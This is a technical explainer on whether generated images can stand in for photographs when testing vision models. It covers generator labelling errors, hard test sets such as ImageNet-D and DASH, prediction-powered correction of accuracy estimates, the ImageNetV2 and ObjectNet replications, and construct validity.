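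A large F also doesn't mean the weakness matters. In another of Sarkar's experiments, F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 after retraining, while the segmentation score rose to 0.998 out of 1. The few remaining errors depended strongly on camera angle.

### The generator's mistakes among the model's failures

Generators sometimes draw the wrong object. A small share of such images hardly affects average accuracy, but they can make up a large share of the failures a test finds. Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images, and 200 of them don't show the object in the prompt. The model usually outputs what is really there, so the test marks 180 of these as failures. The model also misclassifies 490 of the 9,800 good images. Of the 670 recorded failures, 180, or 27 percent, are the generator's mistakes.

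In general, if e is the share of images with the wrong object, m the share of these that the test marks as failures, and f the model's error rate on good images, the generator's share of the reported failures is

em / [em + (1 − e)f].

With the same generator, this share grows as models improve. It would be 8 percent at a true error rate of 20 percent, but 65 percent at a true error rate of 1 percent. Labels therefore need the most careful checking when the best models are tested.

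Keeping only images that several models fail on makes the problem worse, because no model can find an object that isn't there. Suppose four models all fail on 170 of the images where the generator drew the wrong object, but only 100 of the good ones. The generator's mistakes then make up 63 percent of the images kept.

Automatic filters help, though they can also remove valid images. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to check that each image contained both the object and the requested condition. People found both more often in the images that passed. But the researchers set the threshold for the object so high that a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs of that class would fail.

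The filter also kept far fewer images in some conditions than in others. It kept 93 percent of images with no added condition, 80 percent of those in the grass, 48 percent of those in the rain and 30 percent of those that also had to include a person. Many of the rejected images were probably wrong. But if the filter also rejects images in which rain hides most of the object, the remaining images make rain look easier than it is. People should therefore also check a sample of the rejected images.

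### Test sets made to be difficult

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *ImageNet-D*, a public test set of generated images that models misclassify. They used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, producing images such as a bench in a swimming pool. A CLIP model classified 94 to 96 percent of these images correctly, compared with 75 percent of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then kept only the images that four chosen models all misclassified and had people check them, which left 4,835. On these, ResNet-101 scored 13 percent, 55 points lower than on ImageNet.

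That drop mostly reflects how the images were selected. It doesn't measure how sensitive models are to unusual backgrounds or materials, since the complete collection was easier for CLIP than ordinary photographs. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs in the same way.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Difficult photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
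| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

The selected photographs were even harder than the generated images, by 7 to 11 points. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 chose between the correct label and one plausible wrong label, so guessing would score 50 percent. The comparison shows that images on which four models fail tend to make other models fail too, whether the images are generated or real. But it doesn't show that any of the models would fail on a photograph of a bench in a swimming pool, because the difficult photographs show other scenes.

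The human check was fairly thorough. Workers judged whether they could recognise the object and whether someone could use it as that object, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed hidden test questions. On a sample, agreement was 91 percent. If the other 9 percent were all mislabelled, they could account for about a tenth of ResNet-101's errors, but nearly a third of MiniGPT-4's.

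*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) started from real photographs instead. One model captions a photograph, a language model changes one part of the caption, and an editing model changes the picture to match. In one example, huskies pulling a sled became schnauzers, and a network no longer recognised the dog sled. The researchers did not restrict their test set to images that made a model fail, so their average performance drops are easier to interpret than those on ImageNet-D.

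They also rebuilt each photograph with the same system but without editing it. This changed the accuracy of the four classifiers they tested by at most 0.4 points, while the edits lowered it by 4 to 8 points, so the rebuilding didn't cause the drop. But this control can't detect an edit that makes the label wrong. One edit replaced the typewriter in a picture labelled "space bar" with a stapler, which has no space bar.

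Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95 percent. The other 5 percent matter because the drops in accuracy are small. If those images all counted as errors, they would lower accuracy by about 4 points, enough to account for ConvNeXt's entire drop, from 85.4 to 81.2 percent, and about two thirds of ResNet-50's, from 79.9 to 74.0. With only 50 images examined, the true share of bad labels could be well above or below 5 percent. The researchers could feasibly have checked the labels of all 781 edited images, since they did look through all of them for offensive content.

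Some edits also changed people in ways that nobody requested. Turning a woman into a lifeguard changed her apparent gender and made her muscular, and turning people into athletes changed their apparent race. If a model fails on such a picture, the cause may be one of these unrequested changes rather than the new occupation.

### Searching for real images that match

Researchers can also test a search method on a model with a known weakness. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell young faces from older ones, using photographs in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and nearly all the older people did not. Their system, which edits generated faces until the classifier's output changes, correctly ranked the fringe as the most influential feature. This shows that the system can find a large weakness, but not how many of the weaknesses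 it reports in ordinary classifiers are real.

A retraining experiment gives some reason to doubt that photographs cause the same failures as generated images. An ordinary age classifier kept its original output on only 20 percent of the edited faces. After training on such faces, it did so on 97 percent, but its accuracy on real photographs rose only from 86.1 to 86.3 percent. The combinations of features in the edited faces may be too rare in that photo collection to affect average accuracy, or they may not make the classifier fail when they appear in photographs. Testing it on photographs with those combinations would distinguish the two explanations.

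In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) made the most extensive search for real counterparts. They looked for cases where a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in the picture. For each of 380 objects, they made 50 generated images by adjusting the generator's input until the model answered "yes" but a separate object detector did not find the object. They used each generated image to retrieve similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. When a real image caused the same error, they retrieved images similar to it, removed near-duplicates, and checked whether the error recurred.

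For the model PaliGemma, searching with generated images found about 222,000 real images in 3,895 groups, compared with about 99,000 images when searching with written descriptions. Some of the errors would have been hard to guess. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, and another model reported dams in pictures of orange leaves, bare feet and park benches.

The researchers then checked ten images per object by eye. The object was present in 5.2 percent of them and 7.8 percent were ambiguous, which leaves 87 percent as clear errors. They did the same for POPE, a popular test made of photographs labelled by people. Of PaliGemma's 137 supposed errors of this kind on POPE, 25.5 percent were labelling mistakes and 22.6 percent were ambiguous. Models now make so few errors on POPE that labelling mistakes are a large part of the errors still counted, as in the invented example of 10,000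 generated images.

DASH is good evidence that generated images can lead a tester to real weaknesses, but its results can't be turned into an agreement rate like the 85 percent from the studio. DASH counts the real images that caused errors, which doesn't reveal how many of the generated images had no real counterpart. The retrieved images are similar to the generated ones in content but don't match them exactly, and some are cartoons rather than photographs. They also come from a search for errors, so they don't show how often a user would encounter one.

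A weakness in one model may be rare in another. The images found with one model caused the same error in other models 11 to 60 percent of the time on average, with Llama 3.2 the least affected. The error rate also depended on how the question was worded. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 72 percent of its images on average across eleven phrasings, but to only 31 percent when the question was "Is [the object] in the image?", which resembles its training questions. A developer whose product always uses that phrasing would see far fewer errors than the 72 percent average suggests.

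### Confirming a suspected weakness

These studies suggest a practical order of work for a tester who has found, say, that a detector misses wheelchairs in the rain.

1. **Check the images.** Have people label a sample of the failures without seeing the model's output. Include some images that the model got right, because they can have wrong labels too. Remove the generator's mistakes and recalculate the error rate.

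2. **Write down the suspicion and test it on new images.** Generate wheelchairs with and without rain that played no part in the search, preferably with a second generator. If the error rate is no longer higher in the rain, the pattern was probably luck or a quirk of the first generator.

3. **Separate the possible causes.** Rainy pictures may also be darker, and the people in them may carry umbrellas. Generate dark scenes without rain and bright scenes with it, and do the same for the umbrellas. Check that each change leaves everything else alone, and run an unedited reconstruction if the generator works by editing photographs.

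4. **Photograph the same combinations.** Use several wheelchairs, people and places, since one object can be untypical. Decide which photographs to include before running the model. If the model misses 10 percent of wheelchairs in dry weather and 50 percent in the rain, 20 photographs of each will usually be enough to show a difference. Distinguishing 10 from 20 percent takes about 200 of each.

5. **Look for uncontrolled photographs.** Staged pictures can confirm the cause, but strangers' pictures show whether the weakness also appears amid ordinary clutter and with other cameras. Collect them by what they show and not by whether the model fails on them, and keep count of the successes.

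6. **Repeat the test after any repair.** Use new photographs, and include conditions that caused no trouble before, because retraining can move the errors elsewhere.

If suitable photographs can't be found or taken, the weakness remains unconfirmed but not refuted. DASH has this limitation too, because even a collection of billions of images contains few examples of some scenes. A developer may reasonably decide to fix a dangerous failure anyway, especially if it recurs with several generators and people agree that the images are correct.

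## How can a small set of photographs correct a large generated test?

A generated set that is 10 points too easy can still yield an accurate estimate if the tester knows the size of the error. A few hundred photographs with twins are enough to measure it, and the tester can then subtract it from the result of a much larger generated test. If results on the photographs and their twins are correlated, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the photographs alone.

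### The corrected estimate

In the example of 250 scenes, the model was right on 80 percent of the photographs and 90 percent of their twins. Suppose it is then right on 88 percent of 100,000 further generated images. The simplest correction subtracts the 10-point gap, which gives an estimate of 78 percent for real photographs.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) turned this idea into a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many that are easy to get but may be biased. For example, astronomers can have people label a small sample of galaxies as spiral or not, use a vision model to label all of them, and then use the small sample to correct the average of the model's labels. The paper proves that, with large enough samples, a 90 percent interval computed this way contains the true average at least 90 percent of the time.

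Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight w to the correction:

estimate = p − w(t − g),

where p is the accuracy on the photographs, t the accuracy on their twins and g the accuracy on the large generated set. With w = 1 this is the simple subtraction, and with w = 0 it ignores the generated images.

The formula works because t and g both estimate the model's accuracy on generated images, so any difference between them is due to chance. Scores of 90 percent on the twins and 88 percent on the large set suggest that the 250 scenes happened to be slightly easy. The 80 percent on the photographs is then probably slightly too high as well, so the formula lowers it. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate.

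### The best weight

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the results on photographs and twins, and c their covariance, which is positive if the model tends to be right on both versions of the same scenes. With n twins, and a generated set so large that g has almost no random error, the variance of the estimate is

Var = (σ_P² − 2wc + w²σ_T²) / n.

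Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2c + 2wσ_T² = 0, so the best weight is

w = c/σ_T².

Putting this weight back into the first formula gives

Var = (1 − ρ²) σ_P² / n,

where ρ = c/(σ_P σ_T) is the correlation between the results on photographs and twins. The photographs alone have a variance of σ_P²/n, so the correction lowers the variance by the squared correlation.

For right and wrong answers, σ_P² = p(1 − p) and σ_T² = t(1 − t). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which applies the same estimator to AI graders, writes the covariance in a form that is easy to read off a table of counts:

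c = p(q − t),

where q is the share of twins the model gets right among the scenes whose photograph it gets right. In the example q is 198/200, or 0.99, so c = 0.8 × (0.99 − 0.90) = 0.072. The best weight is 0.072/0.09 = 0.8, and the correlation is 0.072/(0.4 × 0.3) = 0.6.

The corrected estimate is therefore 80 − 0.8 × (90 − 88) = 78.4 percent. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the photographs alone. To reach 2.0 points without generated images, the tester would need 250/(1 − 0.36), or roughly 390 photographs.

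A limited number of generated images reduces the benefit. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with n photographs and N further generated images, both the best weight and the squared correlation in the variance formula are multiplied by N/(N + n). In the example, 250 further images would make the photographs as informative as 305 photographs, 1,000 would make them as informative as about 350, and 10,000 as about 385, after which generating more hardly helps.

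Simple subtraction (w = 1) would do almost as well here, with a standard error of 2.1 points. But if the correlation were below 0.375, subtraction would give a less precise estimate than the photographs alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prevent this by estimating w from the data, and prove that in large samples the result is never less precise than using only the photographs.

### What a given correlation is worth

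The benefit rises slowly at first and then steeply. The last column assumes an unlimited number of generated images.

| Correlation between photograph and twin | Variance removed | 250 photographs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 275 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 313 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 391 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 490 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,316 |

Measured correlations for recognition models are mostly in the middle of this range. The Cityscapes twins had correlations of about 0.4 overall and 0.7 for cars and people, and the average counts for the sticky notes in SCAM give correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the type of model. With twins like these, a tester could expect the photographs to count as 1.2 to 2 times as many.

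The correlation here is between one model's results on individual scenes, so a correlation across models can't replace it. Odunlami and colleagues found a strong correlation across their 90 networks, but that doesn't mean a photograph and its generated counterpart usually gave the same result.

The scores don't have to agree, because the formula removes any constant gap between them. But a large gap limits the correlation, as it limits kappa. With accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, the correlation can't exceed 0.67, so the 250 photographs could give at most the precision of 450.

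A tester can try to raise the correlation by scoring each twin by the model's confidence in the correct label, rather than only as right or wrong, since a twin that the model barely gets right may belong to a photograph that it gets wrong. The tester can also generate several twins of each photograph and average the results, which removes some of the generator's randomness. In either case, the tester must compute the same measure for the large set.

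### Two conditions

The twins and the further images must come from the same process, with the same generator, settings and filters, and the same kinds of scenes in the same proportions. Suppose the tester makes the twins from label maps and the further images from short text prompts, and the prompted images are 5 points easier. The difference between t and g is then no longer due to chance alone, and with a weight of 0.8 the estimate is 4 points too high. More images would make the estimate look more certain without removing this error.

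This condition is hard to meet, because the further scenes must resemble the photographed ones although nobody has photographed them. A driving company may have such scenes in its logs of trips with unlabelled pictures. A tester with only 250 photographs has to invent the further scenes and can't be sure the invented mix is right.

The photographs must also be a random sample of the pictures the model will process in use. Only the photographs provide information about real accuracy, so the generated images can't show whether the photographs are representative.

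### Savings in driving and robotics

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives. They replayed 138 real events at intersections in a simulator that reconstructs the scene from the recording, and simulated 781 further events. They used these to estimate the average nearest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the centre of the lane. The correction lowered the variance of the estimates by 83 percent for distance and 82 percent for deviation. For distance, the corrected estimate with 138 real events was as precise as an uncorrected estimate with 807.

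The correlation for the distance was 0.995, far above any reported for recognition models. This is plausible because the distance depends heavily on the positions of the other vehicles, which the simulator copies from the recording. Whether a model detects a half-hidden cyclist depends more on image details, which are harder to reproduce. Even with perfect twins, the 138 events would have been worth only 919, the total number of events, so the shortage of simulated events limited the saving more than the simulator's quality did.

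The method barely helped for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot's speed followed commands in 200 real trials, paired each trial with a simulation, and ran 400 more simulations. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07, so the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3 percent.

They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only about 6 percent lower than with the 200 real trials alone. The paper equates this reduction with running 38 percent more real trials, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so the reduction is equivalent to running about 6 percent more.

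Such a model is more useful if it can learn from other data. One study compared two driving simulators, one of which needs more compute, and trained the model partly on other types of traffic scene. For scenes near long vehicles, the model reduced the number of runs needed on the more compute-intensive simulator from 715 to 303. The correction without the model reduced it to 350.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up toy food and kitchen items. Each evaluation used 60 real objects, a simulated copy of each, and 700 to 2,100 more simulated objects. With correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 between simulated and real results, they needed just over 25 and 20 percent fewer real trials. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the reduction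 disappeared.

By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.72 should save about half of the trials. The actual saving was smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are wider than the usual intervals that rely on large samples. When they ran tests with one simulator in place of reality, intervals from the control-variate method used in earlier driving research contained the true value less often as they added simulations. A tester with only a few dozen photographs should therefore prefer the wider intervals.

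Their experiment also shows how difficult the first condition is to meet. They built the simulated copies from photographs of the real objects, but took the additional objects from existing libraries of 3D models. They removed object types that had no real counterpart, which helps, but the two groups may still differ. The reported savings are based on the width of the intervals, so they don't show whether the estimates were correct.

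### Correcting labels instead of images

A tester who already has many photographs but few labels does not need to generate images. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies the same correction to this case. The "synthetic data" in its subtitle are AI-predicted labels for real photographs.

They estimated the accuracy of five ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's confidence in its answers to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled photographs. They then used a small number of labelled photographs to measure how far this confidence was from the actual accuracy, and corrected for the difference. With the correction, the labelled photographs were as useful as about 50 percent more of them would have been alone, and the five classifiers were ranked closer to their true order. The gain was 29 percent with 10,000 labelled photographs, which left fewer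 unlabelled ones.

This saves labelling work, but the tester still needs the photographs. It also avoids any differences between generated and real images, so a tester who has many unlabelled photographs should try it first.

### Reweighting the generated images

An earlier method corrects the generated set itself. In *Synthetic Data for Model Selection*, Shoshan, Bhonker and colleagues (2021) used generated images to choose the best of several classifiers, so that all the available photographs could be used for training. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 photographs, the selected classifiers had an average error of 17.7 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the usual procedure, which reserved a quarter of the photographs for the choice. With 50,000 photographs, the errors were 6.8 and 6.9 percent.

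Generated images ranked classifiers less well on ImageNet, so Shoshan and colleagues gave each image a weight. They took 50 classifiers whose error rates on photographs they knew, and for each class chose the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σₘ (eₘ − b − Σᵢ wᵢqᵢₘ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where eₘ is classifier m's error on photographs of that class, qᵢₘ records whether it classified generated image i correctly, and b is a constant. The first part makes the weighted result match the real error rates. The second keeps the weights small, so that no single image dominates.

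They then ranked 390 other classifiers. Calibration raised the rank correlation with their order on photographs from 0.893 to 0.986 for images from DiT, a diffusion model, and from −0.363 to 0.978 for images from BigGAN, an older generator. Calibrating with only five classifiers gave 0.965 for DiT and 0.931 for BigGAN.

The BigGAN result is surprising because many of those images are incoherent. Shoshan and colleagues suspect that they still contain features that better classifiers tend to detect. The weights therefore pick out images on which success or failure happens to correlate with real accuracy, without making the images representative. This correlation may not hold for a new type of classifier. The 50 and the 390 classifiers came from a random split of the same public collections, so many of those tested were probably closely related to some of the 50.

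The method also needs a lot of real data, because it uses error rates for each of the 1,000 classes. The researchers varied the number of calibration classifiers but not the number of photographs, so they don't show that the method reduces the number of photographs needed. Someone who still has the photographs could run a new classifier on them. Reweighting is more useful if the photographs are private and their owner can share only the error rates.

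### A lower limit for the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, use generated data to calculate a value that the true error should exceed with high probability. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells, one around each real labelled example, and sort a large number of generated examples into them. In each cell they keep the generated examples with the highest value of

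ℓ(u) − |ℓ(u) − ℓ(s)|,

where ℓ(u) is 1 if the model is wrong on the generated example u and 0 if it is right, and ℓ(s) is the same for the real example s. This value is 1 only if the model is wrong on both. Errors on generated examples therefore don't raise the limit unless the model also fails on the real example nearby.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on three tables, which covered bank customers, loan applicants and census records. With 500 real examples from each table, the calculated limits were between 0.1 and 4.5 percentage points below the true error. Estimates from the 500 examples alone were often more than 10 points too high, because the researchers had deliberately included too many examples of the rarer class.

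There are three reasons not to rely on this method for images yet. The paper didn't test it on images. The generator was trained on the same large set used to calculate the true error, which a tester with 500 examples wouldn't have. And the method gives a lower limit on a model's error, when a buyer usually needs an upper limit. The paper also doesn't report any reduction in the number of real examples needed.

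### When the correction fails

If the correlation is low, the generated images are useless for the correction, but the photographs still give a valid estimate. Even a few photographs are useful, and twenty would be enough to expose the classifier that Odunlami and colleagues trained to fail on them.

Biased photographs are worse, because they can produce a narrow interval that is wrong. Boyeau and colleagues showed this by choosing labelled ImageNet photographs that resembled one particular class. With 50 of them, the 90 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 50 percent of the time. With 500, this fell to 16 percent, because the extra photographs narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

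Giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of photograph raised the share to between 91 and 94 percent. This requires knowing how much more common each kind is in real use than in the sample. Boyeau and colleagues could work this out because they had chosen the photographs by a known rule, but someone who collects pictures from the web usually has to guess.

The correction also applies only to averages. It can show that a detector misses fewer pedestrians overall than expected, even if the detector misses almost all of a small group of them. A tester who needs a figure for each of five conditions has to correct each one separately. With 50 photographs per condition, and the same accuracies and correlation as in the example, the standard error of each estimate would be about 4.5 points.

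Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the photographs. Suppose the 250 photographs all show daytime scenes, and the model gets 60 percent of generated night scenes right but only 30 percent of real ones. Applying the daytime correction to the night scenes gives 80 − 0.8 × (90 − 60) = 56 percent, with a standard error of about 2 points. This estimate is 26 points too high, and the tester could not detect the error from the calculation.

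## Does agreement with a photo collection carry over to real use?

Agreement with a photo collection carries over to real use only as far as the collection resembles the pictures a model will process there, and that resemblance is often weaker than people expect. A model's scores on two sets of ordinary photographs can differ by more than ten points, even when the second set was assembled by copying the procedure of the first. If no photographs exist, a tester can collect partial evidence that a generated test is valid, but nobody has found a full substitute for comparing it with real photographs.

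### Two gaps

Let g be a model's accuracy on a generated set, c its accuracy on a collection of photographs and u its accuracy in use. Then

g − u = (g − c) + (c − u).

Comparing generated images with a photo collection measures only the difference between scores on the two (g − c), not how either compares with real use. If scores are 3 points higher on the generated images than on the collection, and 12 points higher on the collection than in real use, the generated test overstates real performance by 15 points. The two gaps can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

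The second gap often arises because the collection and real use have different mixes of conditions. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 92 percent of pedestrians by day and 70 percent at night, both in the collection and in use. If 10 percent of the pedestrians in the collection appear at night, the detector scores 89.8 percent there. If 40 percent of the pedestrians in real use appear at night, it finds only 83.2 percent. A tester who knows the real mix, for example from a fleet's logs, can reweight the results to match it. Reweighting doesn't help when photographs of the same kind differ in difficulty for reasons nobody recorded, as happened with ImageNet.

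### Repeating ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They searched the same photo site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select those containing the named object, as the makers of ImageNet had done. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original photographs.

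Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs. These are four of them, in percent correct.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The order of the models hardly changed, so the two collections had good ranking agreement and poor score agreement. Chance can't explain the drop, because 10,000 photographs are enough to measure accuracy to within about a point. Each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.1 extra points on ImageNetV2. If researchers' years of choosing models by their ImageNet scores had caused overfitting, later models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. This doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

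Recht and colleagues favoured the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they drew three sets from the same pool and removed the mislabelled images from each by hand.

| Pictures chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Those that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |
| Any that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
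| Matched to ImageNet's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |

The choice of pictures moved the average accuracy by about 14 points. If models scored exactly the same on a generated set as on ImageNet, the generated set would be about 2 points too hard compared with the first of these photo sets and 12 points too easy compared with the last, even though all three photo sets are correctly labelled and come from the same website.

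### A bias in the matching

Most of the 11.8-point drop probably came from a statistical bias that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues discovered (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). About ten workers judged each picture, so its selection frequency was a noisy measurement, and the same measured frequency could imply different true frequencies in different pools of pictures.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose every picture is either clear or unclear, and each worker has a 90 percent chance of selecting a clear one and a 60 percent chance of selecting an unclear one. ImageNet, which people have already filtered, is 90 percent clear, and the raw Flickr pool is 40 percent clear. A picture that 8 of 10 workers selected has a 94 percent chance of being clear if it comes from ImageNet, but only a 52 percent chance if it comes from the raw pool, because many unclear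 pictures there got 8 votes by luck. Matching the two sets by votes therefore puts many pictures in the new set that are harder than you would expect from their votes.

The researchers confirmed this by showing each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2 had scored slightly higher in the original measurement. When they repeated the matching with only five workers per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise were the cause.

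They then estimated how models would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements reduced the drop to 5.7 points. That figure is still affected by noise, because 40 workers are also a sample. A standard correction for the remaining bias brought it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the last estimate, about 8 points of the drop came from the matching. The exact share depends on the model they fitted, but by all three estimates the matching accounts for at least half of the drop.

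Anyone who matches generated images to photographs by a noisy score, such as a quick difficulty rating or the output of an automatic filter, faces the same problem. Having new raters score both sets again after matching shows whether the sets still match.

Wrong labels could explain part of the remaining gap in scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. They took pictures on which two very different models agreed, and measured how much more often the shared answer contradicted ImageNetV2's labels than corrected ImageNet labels. This assumes the models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets. If ImageNetV2's photographs are harder, some of the 436 may be the models' errors. And since about 12 percent of ImageNet's own labels are wrong, it isn't clear that label errors lower scores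 more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

### ObjectNet's staged photographs

ImageNetV2 was meant to be the same as ImageNet. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead tried to remove patterns common in web photographs, such as chairs shown upright, from the front and in a dining room. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects at home. An app assigned each person an object, one of four rooms and one of three camera angles. The person then turned the object to match an animated box on the phone's screen, which showed one of 50 orientations. The researchers discarded about half of the pictures, many of which were photographs of a screen, and kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

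On those shared classes, six well-known models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet. People still recognised about 95 percent of the objects, so only a small share of the pictures were impossible to recognise.

The researchers attribute most of the drop to the controls. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms by one model's accuracy, then averaged the results over all objects. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in an object's best room than in its worst. The gap was the same for viewpoints and 20 points for orientations. They argue that accuracy would be nearly uniform if these conditions didn't matter.

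That argument leaves out chance. An average class has 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a model's true accuracy is 30 percent in every room, chance alone will put the best of the four rooms about 15 points ahead of the worst, and the best of three viewpoints about 11 points ahead. The chance difference is smaller for classes that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, so the controls may well have had some effect, but the published comparison can't show how much. Ranking the rooms by accuracy on half of the pictures and measuring the difference on the other half would remove the problem.

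*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises a different objection. The tested models give each picture one label, but many of the pictures show several objects, and the researchers did not crop them to the intended one. Part of the drop may therefore reflect uncertainty about which object to name.

ObjectNet's photos also don't represent any particular use. A robot that tidies up after children may see many chairs on their sides, whereas a shopping app rarely will. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet shows that a good ImageNet score doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere, but it isn't an estimate of either product's error rate.

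### How newer models compare

The best models no longer show the large drops seen in 2019. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists results for models trained on captioned web pictures, with no special training for ImageNet. These are the five with the highest ImageNet scores, excluding an earlier version of PEcore.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
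| LiT-22B | 85.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| PEcore G | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP2-g | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 |

All five models lose 5 to 6 points on ImageNetV2, about half the drop measured in 2019. Their higher accuracy explains only part of this improvement. The line Recht and colleagues fitted to the older models predicts that a model with PEcore's ImageNet score would get 74.6 percent on ImageNetV2, but PEcore gets 80.2 percent.

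Three of the models no longer show the gap on ObjectNet, but the comparison favors them because the ObjectNet score covers only 113 classes, while the ImageNet score covers 1,000. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, PEcore scores 79.0.

The choice of collection still affects which model looks best. Across these five models, the ImageNet ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the ImageNetV2 ranking and −0.6 with the ObjectNet ranking. Five models are too few to generalise from, but the differences are large. CoCa leads PEcore by 0.9 points on ImageNet and trails it by 5.5 on ObjectNet. A generated test that perfectly reproduced ImageNet's ranking would mislead someone whose pictures resemble ObjectNet's. *Perception Encoder* suggests that a private Google collection used to train some competing models was probably tuned for ImageNet. But LiT-22B was also trained on that collection, and it does well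 on ObjectNet.

Fitting a model to a collection can widen the gaps again. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for the same PEcore network with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's training photographs. The network scored 89.3 percent on ImageNet, 81.6 on ImageNetV2 and 80.2 on ObjectNet. These scores are 3.9 points higher than the table's on ImageNet, 1.4 higher on ImageNetV2 and 8 lower on ObjectNet, although the two papers may have run the ObjectNet test differently. The DINOv3 network has similar gaps, with scores of 88.4, 81.4 and 79.0 percent.

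### What does the test measure?

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have to ask whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test that does has construct validity, a term that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A test can be reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out part of what it is supposed to cover.

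*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual kinds of evidence, which apply directly to generated test sets. One example is a set meant to measure how well detectors find pedestrians at night.

The test set should cover the situations that "at night" refers to, such as unlit roads, wet asphalt and people in dark clothes, not only the ones that are easy to generate. Measurement theorists call this content validity.

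Detectors that do well on the generated set should also do well on other night tests, including photographs and images from another generator. This agreement between similar tests is called convergent validity, and most comparisons of generated and real images examine it.

**Independence from other things.** The score shouldn't depend on anything the test isn't about, such as file format or whether a model has trained on the same generator's pictures. This is discriminant validity, and testers often forget it. Suppose the correlation across detectors between generated night scores and real night scores is 0.8, which sounds good. Suppose also that each of the two has a correlation of 0.9 with ordinary daytime scores. The correlation that remains when general ability is held constant is

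(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)] ≈ −0.05.

The generated night set then adds nothing to what the daytime scores already show. Few papers on generated images include this calculation, although it requires only one more column of results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks for AI models for evidence of agreement with similar tests and independence from different ones.

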